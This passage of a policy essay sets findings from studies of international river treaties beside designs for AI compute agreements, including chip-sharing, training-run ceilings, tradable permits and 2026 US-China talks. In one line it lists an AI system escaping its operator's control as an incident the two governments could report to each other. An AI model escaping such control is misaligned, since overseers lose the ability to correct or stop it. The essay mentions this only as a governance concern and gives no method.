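| Flexible only | Promise to consult | 27 points lower |
| Both | Percentage of the flow | 20 points lower |

They overstate the result when they conclude that only formulas with both qualities contribute positively to cooperation. The model gives a bonus of 68 points for having both, but the separate penalties for each quality, 62 and 27 points, outweigh it, so a treaty with a percentage formula still scores lower than one with no formula. It scores 42 points higher than a treaty with a fixed volume, but only 7 points higher than one with a promise to consult. The study is fairly good evidence against fixed volumes, but it gives much less reason to prefer a percentage to a vaguer arrangement.

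Treaties with no formula probably score best because countries that expect no trouble over water don't bother to include one. Dinar and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation.

Among the institutions, enforcement raised the score by about 30 points. So did "self-enforcement", a category that combines side payments, benefit sharing and issue linkage. Provisions for adapting to droughts or other changes in flow added about 19 points, although this result was weaker. A dispute procedure lowered the score by about 19 points. Monitoring had no clear effect. A commission had no clear effect either, but 96 percent of the pairs in the dataset had one, which left very few without one for comparison.

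Dinar and colleagues' results suggest that some variability in rainfall encourages countries to cooperate, while a lot of it makes cooperation harder. The turning point comes when the standard deviation of monthly rainfall is about equal to the average, somewhat above the typical level in their sample. They cite *Geography of international water conflict* (Yoffe, Fiske and colleagues, 2004), which linked the events to maps and climate data, as evidence that variable water supplies increase political tension. The usual argument for flexibility implies that flexible formulas work better on the most variable rivers, but Dinar and colleagues did not test this.

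### Where the findings agree

| Provision | Tir and Stinnett | Mitchell and Zawahri | Dinar and colleagues | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible allocation | Not tested | Not tested | Better than fixed volumes | One study only |
| Monitoring and data exchange | Helps as part of the score | Data exchange helps | No clear effect of monitoring | Partial agreement |
| Enforcement | Helps as part of the score | Helps | Helps | Agreement |
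| Dispute procedure | Helps as part of the score | Not among the most effective | Less cooperation | Conflict |
| Commission | Helps as part of the score | More agreements, but more armed disputes | No clear effect | Conflict |
| Issue linkage | Not tested | Not tested | Helps, grouped with payments | One study only |

Enforcement has the most consistent support, but researchers may have defined it differently. Using the same Oregon State treaty data, Tir and Stinnett found an enforcement provision in 7 percent of treaties, while Dinar and colleagues found one for 43 percent of country pairs. Counting pairs explains part of the gap, since a single treaty among nine countries creates 36 pairs. The two teams also chose different treaties and may have classified the provisions differently.

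The apparent agreement among the three studies is also weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be, because all three take their information on treaty contents at least partly from the same database and could share its mistakes. They also measure what a treaty provides for on paper, so a commission that meets every month can have the same score as one that hasn't met for ten years.

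All of the data predates India's decision in 2025 to put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. Dinar and colleagues cite research that credits the Indus commission with much of the stable cooperation between India and Pakistan since 1960, and they could not have predicted from their data that India would stop taking part. The studies are better suited to detecting frequent, moderate disputes than a powerful state's rare decision to stop participating in a treaty.

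### Good treaties or good neighbours

Countries choose which treaties to sign, and those that get on well may choose better ones, which is known as the selection problem. Zawahri and Mitchell (2011), in *Fragmented governance of international rivers*, found that whether countries sign a two-party treaty or a wider one depends on their interests, the costs of negotiating and the distribution of power. These factors could also affect whether they fight later.

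Suppose 50 friendly pairs of countries each have a 2 percent chance of an armed dispute in a given year, and 50 hostile pairs each have a 10 percent chance. Forty of the friendly pairs and ten of the hostile ones each set up a commission that has no effect on disputes. The pairs with a commission will average 3.6 percent and those without one 8.4 percent, so the commissions will seem to cut the risk of a dispute by more than half.

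The bias can also run the other way and make an effective commission look slightly harmful. Suppose instead that forty hostile pairs and ten friendly ones set up a commission, and that it halves their risk. Their risk will then average 4.2 percent, while that of the pairs without a commission will average 3.6 percent.

Tir and Stinnett think the second situation is more realistic. They cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that past conflict did not predict whether countries signed a river treaty or how many institutions the treaty had. Water scarcity did predict both, which suggests that countries build institutions where they expect difficulty. They also modelled treaty signing and the outbreak of disputes together, and report that treaty design still had an effect of its own. This is the most serious attempt in these three studies to address selection, but such models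 depend on assumptions about why countries sign.

Mitchell and Zawahri studied only pairs of countries that already had a river claim against each other, which removes some of the difference between friendly and hostile pairs. But this leaves out cases where a treaty stopped a grievance from becoming a claim. Brochmann and Hensel's work on negotiations has the same limitation.

Dinar and colleagues controlled for each pair's history of armed disputes but admit that this may not have been enough. They suggest that dispute procedures look harmful because countries expecting conflict are more likely to adopt them, yet they treat the good results for enforcement as its real effect. Selection could explain those results too, because a government that intends to comply loses little by accepting penalties, while one that expects to cheat has good reason to refuse them. Enforcement may therefore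 have the best record of any provision because the countries that adopt it are mainly those that would have behaved well anyway.

A better test would follow the same two countries before and after they added a provision, and compare them with similar pairs that didn't add it. Dinar and colleagues couldn't do this because they reduced each pair's history to a single average. Tir and Stinnett had data for every year but pooled all the pairs, so their estimate relies partly on comparing different pairs of countries.

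### When the upstream state is stronger

None of the three studies reports separate results for treaties in which the upstream state is the more powerful one, as China is on the Mekong. Tir and Stinnett found that having one country upstream of the other more than doubles the odds of an armed dispute. They also found that pairs of countries with unequal power had slightly fewer disputes than evenly matched pairs, perhaps because the weaker country gives in. But they examined position and power separately, not in combination.

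Their measure of power divides the stronger country's capabilities by the weaker one's, regardless of which is upstream. Dinar and colleagues did the same with national income and found no clear effect. Such a measure treats China's advantage over Laos and India's advantage over Bhutan as the same kind of inequality, although China is upstream of Laos and India is downstream of Bhutan. If an advantage upstream and an advantage downstream have opposite effects, the two could cancel out.

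*Dam Thy Neighbor* (Fan 2025), a paper for a 2026 economics conference, does take account of which side is stronger, but it measures the harm that dams do downstream and doesn't test treaty provisions. Fan studied 1,525 dams completed between 2001 and 2013, using satellite images of lights at night as a rough measure of economic activity. The analysis covers about 75,000 small areas near rivers in 95 countries, including 106 pairs of countries in which one had built a dam upstream of the other.

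To separate the effect of a dam from everything else along a river, Fan calculated what share of the water at each place comes from the dammed branch. Suppose a dam stands on a branch carrying 60 cubic metres a second. Just below the dam, all the water has come through it. After a tributary adds 20, the dammed share is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. After another adds 40, it is 50 percent. Fan then compared places in the same county or district that had different shares, since they would probably have grown at similar rates without the dam.

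Hydroelectric dams reduced the growth of lights downstream by about 2 percent on average, and by about 4 percent on irrigated farmland. For the same share of dammed water, the estimated harm from a foreign dam was more than twice that from a domestic one, as one would expect if governments care less about damage across the border.

The harm depended on relations between the two countries. Fan counted how many of 51 major international organisations both belonged to. North and South Korea shared 10, the fewest of any pair, and Turkey and Georgia shared 18, the median. For countries with 10 shared memberships, foreign dams reduced the downstream country's growth in lights by an estimated 3 percent or so of the average. With 18, the estimated loss was close to zero. Similar voting at the United Nations and similar political systems were also associated with less harm, but only shared memberships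 still had a clear effect when Fan tested all the measures together.

Economic size made less difference. The estimated harm was about the same whether the two economies were similar in size or the upstream one was far larger. It disappeared only where the downstream economy was vastly larger, as India's is compared with Bhutan's, and that result probably depends on a few extreme pairs of countries.

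Fan's results have a selection problem too, because countries that share many memberships, such as Austria and the Netherlands, are alike in many other ways. Fan checked whether the downstream countries in such pairs were better at coping with drought, and found that any difference was too small to explain the result. Fan also used news reports to track each pair's relations from year to year. Dams did less harm when relations improved, but these estimates were less precise.

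Shared membership in international organizations may help by giving governments more places to negotiate and more to lose from a quarrel. It doesn't guarantee restraint, since the US and China both belong to the World Trade Organization and have still cut each other off from chips and minerals.

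## Designing an international agreement on AI compute

Nearly all the river treaties in these studies divide water among states that all expect to use it. A compute agreement could divide chips in the same way, limit how much compute anyone may use, or deny chips to states outside the agreement. Most proposals from AI safety researchers would limit or deny compute, and river states have seldom tried either approach with water.

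### Sharing, limiting and denying

An agreement's purpose largely determines who has to join it and how a breach would come to light.

| Purpose | Who has to join | Typical breach | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a supply | Main suppliers and their buyers | Promised chips don't arrive | The buyer, within months |
| Limit everyone's use | Every state that could build large clusters | A secret data centre | Perhaps nobody |
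| Deny chips to outsiders | Every important supplier | A middleman resells chips | Perhaps nobody until the chips turn up |

An agreement to share chips is the easiest kind to police because the buyer can count what arrives, as Texas farmers do with water from the Rio Grande. River treaties sometimes also set limits, such as the cap on how much water India can store on the western rivers of the Indus, but limits on chips would be harder to enforce because a room full of chips is much easier to hide than a dam.

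The closest river parallel to denying a country chips is the 1959 Nile treaty between Egypt and Sudan. It allocated no water to Ethiopia, so Ethiopia had no obligations under it when it built its own dam. A country shut out of a chip agreement would likewise have strong reason to build its own supply, and it would have no duty to let anyone inspect it.

### Chips in return for regulation

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) combines denial with sharing. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology. Belfield borrows this structure for a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

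To import advanced chips, a state would first need a new International AI Agency to certify that its regulation of domestic AI developers met a common standard. The state would have to require developers to notify the government before their largest training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests.

Belfield would introduce enforcement in stages, starting with a registry of chips, followed by custody records, random audits and security features inside the chips. The proposal relies on there being few companies that could stop cooperating. By Belfield's count, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

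This design is attractive because it ties safety rules to something governments already want. Eligibility also depends on what a state does, so China could qualify in principle, whereas current American rules keep the newest chips from China however well it regulates them.

But certification would only give a state permission to buy chips, and in a shortage it might get none. The same was true of the country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. A river state in that position would ask for a guaranteed amount of water, and a government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would probably ask for a guaranteed number of chips.

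The rules on withdrawal need particular care. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a chip agreement had a similar clause, a government could import as many chips as possible, give notice and keep them. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by including rules that freeze a state's imports during the notice period and keep inspectors in place for chips already delivered.

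The nuclear record also shows that suppliers can stop denying technology to an outsider once it succeeds without help. India never joined the NPT. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers tightened their controls, but in 2008 they granted India an exemption that let it buy civil nuclear technology.

### Limits on everyone's training

A more ambitious proposal would stop the most powerful AI from being built anywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, argue that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

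The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations.

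Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² calculations and about four years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group of that size could break the prohibition only very slowly. This seems to be why the limit is so low. But finding unmonitored groups just over the limit would be much harder than enforcing the American rule on overseas data centres.

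Better software could undo the limits on chips by letting developers train the same model with fewer of them. To keep the agreement enforceable, the coalition would also restrict research into more efficient training. River treaties have no equivalent restriction, since an upstream farmer who learns to grow the same crop with less water eases the shortage for everyone.

Scher and colleagues propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects. A member that left could expect the same treatment, because a halt works only if it covers every country. An upstream state that leaves a river treaty, by contrast, can usually do as it likes with its water.

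They admit that the plan would cost industry a lot and mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they think the political will doesn't exist.

Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a similar "pause button" in 2025, with more emphasis on hardware. Their scheme includes export controls, quotas on chip production and limits built into the chips. They note that regulatory proposals often cite an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, or a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ calculations a second. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s, which at half speed would pass the training ceiling in less than three days.

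Offline licensing would make the supply of compute more like the flow of a river. A chip would stop working unless its owner kept renewing a digital permission. An upstream state could then cut off compute it had already delivered, so a suspension would harm the downstream state immediately. The downstream state would become as dependent on its supplier as Bangladesh is on India at the Farakka Barrage. It would probably accept such chips only if a joint body issued the permissions, and might refuse them even then.

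Any fixed ceiling on training compute weakens as software improves. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations would allow a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ to train today. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the ceiling, using tests of how capable a model can be when trained with a given amount of compute.

The default matters here too. If nobody updates a sharing agreement, its quota becomes too small, which hurts the buyer. A ceiling instead becomes too generous, which helps whichever member most wants to race ahead, and that member could block the panel to prevent an update. A safer default would lower the ceiling automatically each year unless the members agreed to stop.

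### Tradable permits

Governments could also limit compute the way some limit pollution, by setting a total, issuing permits up to that total and letting holders trade them. Farmers in Australia's Murray-Darling basin already trade water under a cap on total use.

Suppose the members allow 10 million advanced chips to operate at once. They give permits for 6 million to the upstream state and 4 million to the downstream state, which has only 2 million chips. Companies upstream want to run 8 million. If they rent the 2 million spare permits for $1,000 each per year, the downstream state earns $2 billion a year. The initial allocation of permits therefore works as a side payment, and a poor country can earn money from its permits before it has the chips to use them.

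Trade also moves compute to the highest bidder, which could be a military power. In this example the upstream state ends up with 80 percent of the chips. Rivals would probably insist on a cap for each holder, even though this would lower the price sellers could get.

Enforcement would require counting every member's chips and setting a penalty higher than the cost of the missing permits. If a state sold its permits and then withdrew to run its own chips without limit, total compute use could exceed the agreed cap. The agreement could let states sell only one year's permits at a time, so that a departing member would have few to sell in advance.

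### How the designs compare with river treaties

| | Secure Chips Agreement | US-China halt | Pause button | Tradable permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States with certified AI rules | US and China first, then all states | All states, eventually | All states with many chips |
| Limit | No advanced chips for uncertified states | Size of training runs and unmonitored clusters | Size of training runs, chip production | Total chips in operation |
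| Inducement | Access to chips | Security, permitted AI services | Protection from dangerous AI | Income from spare permits |
| Enforcement | Import bans, audits | Inspections, sanctions, disruption | Licences, limits in chips, fines | Penalties for missing permits |
| Cost of leaving | No new chips | Treatment as an outsider | Chip licences could lapse | No more permit income |

All four have something like a joint commission, with far more to inspect than any river commission has. The permit scheme comes closest to an allocation formula, but it gives a state the right to run chips without ensuring that anyone will sell chips to that state.

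The US-China halt would give the two governments leading it equal votes, as the United States and Canada have on the International Joint Commission. But that commission's members are impartial, while a council of two governments would deadlock whenever they disagreed. The council would need an outside decision-maker for technical questions, such as whether a cluster had exceeded the compute limit.

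### What governments have agreed so far

The US and China took a first step during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use instead of artificial intelligence. The next exchange was due by November.

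Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. River states have had the same problem with vague promises to share information. China's agreement to send readings to the Mekong River Commission became useful because it specified the stations and the season. The two governments might start with a short list of AI incidents, such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI system escaping its operator's control.

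The White House doesn't want the talks to lead much further. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

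None of this covers the supply of compute. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

Four days before that meeting, the US and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. By mid-2026 the initiative included 24 countries, plus Taiwan and the European Union, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

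In the declaration, the signatories promise to strengthen protection of sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, as quoted by Park (2026) in a Korean article for iNews24. They also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

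The original ten signatories included South Korea for its memory chips and Qatar for its gas and helium, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, which control the two stages of chipmaking with the fewest suppliers. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week.

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security", but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It also doesn't secure its signatories' supply, since Singapore signed it in the same week that the US began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there.

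The US State Department has proposed up to $50 million for a system that would use cryptography to verify cargo, starting in Panama. This could help track chips in transit, where remote location checks don't work. The department also plans a $250 million fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of either amount the government had committed.

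To countries outside it, the initiative looks more like denial. In August the State Department had prepared a letter telling 35 governments to choose between its coalition and a rival Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

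### An illustrative sharing agreement

The following terms are the author's own illustration of how parts of river treaties might be combined in an agreement on chips. They are not a published proposal, and the numbers are only for convenience.

Each year, the downstream members together may buy 1 million chip-equivalents or 25 percent of certified output, whichever is greater. A chip-equivalent is a score that combines processing speed and memory. Certified output is everything the upstream members' companies make, including chips made abroad or kept at home.

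| Certified output | 25 percent of output | Downstream members may buy | Left for upstream members and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 750,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 4 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| 6 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 4.5 million |

If output falls from 4 million to 3 million, the upstream members bear the whole loss. If it rises to 6 million, they keep 1.5 million of the extra 2 million.

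The minimum would be unreasonable in a disaster, because if output fell to 1 million, the upstream members would have to sell everything. So when output is less than twice the minimum, each side gets half. At 1.6 million, for example, the downstream members could buy 800,000. At 2 million, half equals the minimum of 1 million, so the amount they can buy doesn't jump when the emergency rule begins.

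The minimum also has to keep up with growth. Each year it could rise to two-thirds of the previous year's downstream share, if that was more than 1 million. If output reached 12 million, the downstream members could buy 3 million, and the next year's minimum would be 2 million.

Under the agreement, companies would have to sell the chips at the price they charge comparable customers at home. If a company refused, its government would have to buy the chips and resell them. If the buyers didn't take their chips within six months, the seller could offer them elsewhere, so a case like the H200s stored in Hong Kong would not tie up supply indefinitely.

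In return, the downstream members declare all their advanced chips, admit inspectors and prevent resale to outsiders. Those with minerals, gas or helium guarantee a supply to the chipmakers. These commitments must clearly be worth more to the upstream members than the chips cost them, because a deal that barely compensates the supplier is the first to fail in a shortage.

**Measurement.** A joint commission with equal numbers of members from each side collects factory reports, visits plants and publishes the output every quarter. In years when output exceeds 4 million chips, hiding 100,000 would reduce the downstream share by 25,000, so the commission should concentrate its checks in those years. It revises the chip score annually, and the old score stays in force if the members can't agree.

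**Disputes.** Every dispute goes first to a neutral expert, who has sixty days to decide technical questions, such as how many H100s a new chip counts as. The expert passes legal questions to a panel of arbitrators. If a government won't appoint its arbitrators, an outside institution appoints them. Sending every dispute to the expert first avoids the contest between two forums that delayed the Indus cases for more than five years.

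**Suspension.** A government can't suspend deliveries until the expert or the panel has found a breach. Even then, 90 percent of the chips continue to arrive for a year while the two sides negotiate. The other 10 percent go into storage under the commission's seal, so the upstream members can't use them. At an output of 6 million, 1.35 million chips would be delivered and 150,000 stored. Stored chips lose value quickly, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Data exchange and inspections continue in full.

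A smaller breach has a smaller penalty. If a downstream member lets 20,000 chips go to outsiders, its next allocation falls by 40,000.

A member must give two years' notice before leaving the agreement. During that time it can't buy more chips than it did in the year before it gave notice, and inspectors keep access to chips it bought under the agreement.

### Military rivalry

The most obvious objection is that no government will guarantee chips to a country it may have to fight. India and Pakistan kept to their river treaty through several wars, but the water in Pakistan's canals could not help its army attack India, whereas chips can support cyberattacks and weapons design. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running a permitted commercial service one month without knowing what it would run the next.

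A sharing agreement therefore probably has to start with downstream states that the suppliers don't regard as military rivals, such as India, Brazil or Malaysia. The US and China would be more likely to agree on limits that applied to both. The two arrangements could coexist. If the US and China agreed on a ceiling for training runs, for example, a separate agreement could guarantee other countries enough chips to run existing models.

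That leaves China outside the supply agreement, with the same incentives as Ethiopia had on the Nile. The upstream members could keep selling China older chips and offer it full membership if it accepted the same inspections as everyone else. But the US might still reject China's application because of concerns that inspections could not resolve.

### Substitution

A downstream member may also leave once it can make its own chips or buy them from China. Most countries are far from being able to do either, and China needs Huawei's chips at home. A guaranteed supply would also give members less reason to build an expensive chip industry of their own.

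The agreement could plan for new producers by making any member that produces more than, say, 5 percent of certified output an upstream member. That member would have to share its own chips, much as the US and Mexico each owe the other water. A new producer might prefer to leave, but it would lose access to the other members' chips, which would probably still be better than its own for some years.

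Substitution is a bigger problem for agreements that limit or deny compute than for agreements to share it. In a sharing agreement, a state that makes its own chips reduces the demand on everyone else, but in a halt, a single state with uninspected chip factories could defeat the agreement's purpose.

### Cheating

Suppose a member caught cheating has 4 million chips and expects another million this year. If the other members suspend all deliveries for a year, it still has 4 million, 20 percent fewer than it expected. A government that valued secret military work more than the million chips it lost would accept the penalty.

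Some cheating may be tolerable in an agreement to share compute. If a member resells some chips or hides a few data centres, the others lose part of what they were promised, but the agreement still largely achieves its purpose. The commission can find large discrepancies by sampling, and the members can reduce later deliveries in response.

Under a halt, the same amount of cheating could be disastrous if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, which is why their proposal goes as far as disrupting other countries' projects. But threatening disruption could itself start a conflict, especially with a nuclear power, and the evidence for a violation might be uncertain. Negotiators would need to decide in advance how much proof would justify each response.

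### The upstream state's freedom to refuse

The US can already license chips to whomever it likes and change the rules whenever it wants. Under the illustrative agreement, it would have to give up that freedom in exchange for promises from weaker countries. Kratsios has also said that the US rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

The United States might still gain from an agreement that guarantees other countries a supply of chips. American controls depend on other governments, including the Dutch and the Malaysian, to stop sales and resales, and those governments now cooperate partly under threat of new restrictions. A guaranteed supply would give them their own reason to enforce the rules. The agreement would also let inspectors into data centres that the US now knows about mainly from company reports, and would give American chipmakers more predictable customers.

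These benefits would be worth most to the US while it needs help with enforcement, minerals and energy. If it found other sources, or decided it could compel cooperation more easily, it could stop chip deliveries, as India stopped carrying out the Indus treaty, and arbitrators could do little about it. Downstream members could protect themselves somewhat by buying their share early each year and placing part of it in data centres they own jointly with American companies. Those companies would then lose money in a cutoff too, and Nvidia's months of lobbying over the H200 suggest they would object.
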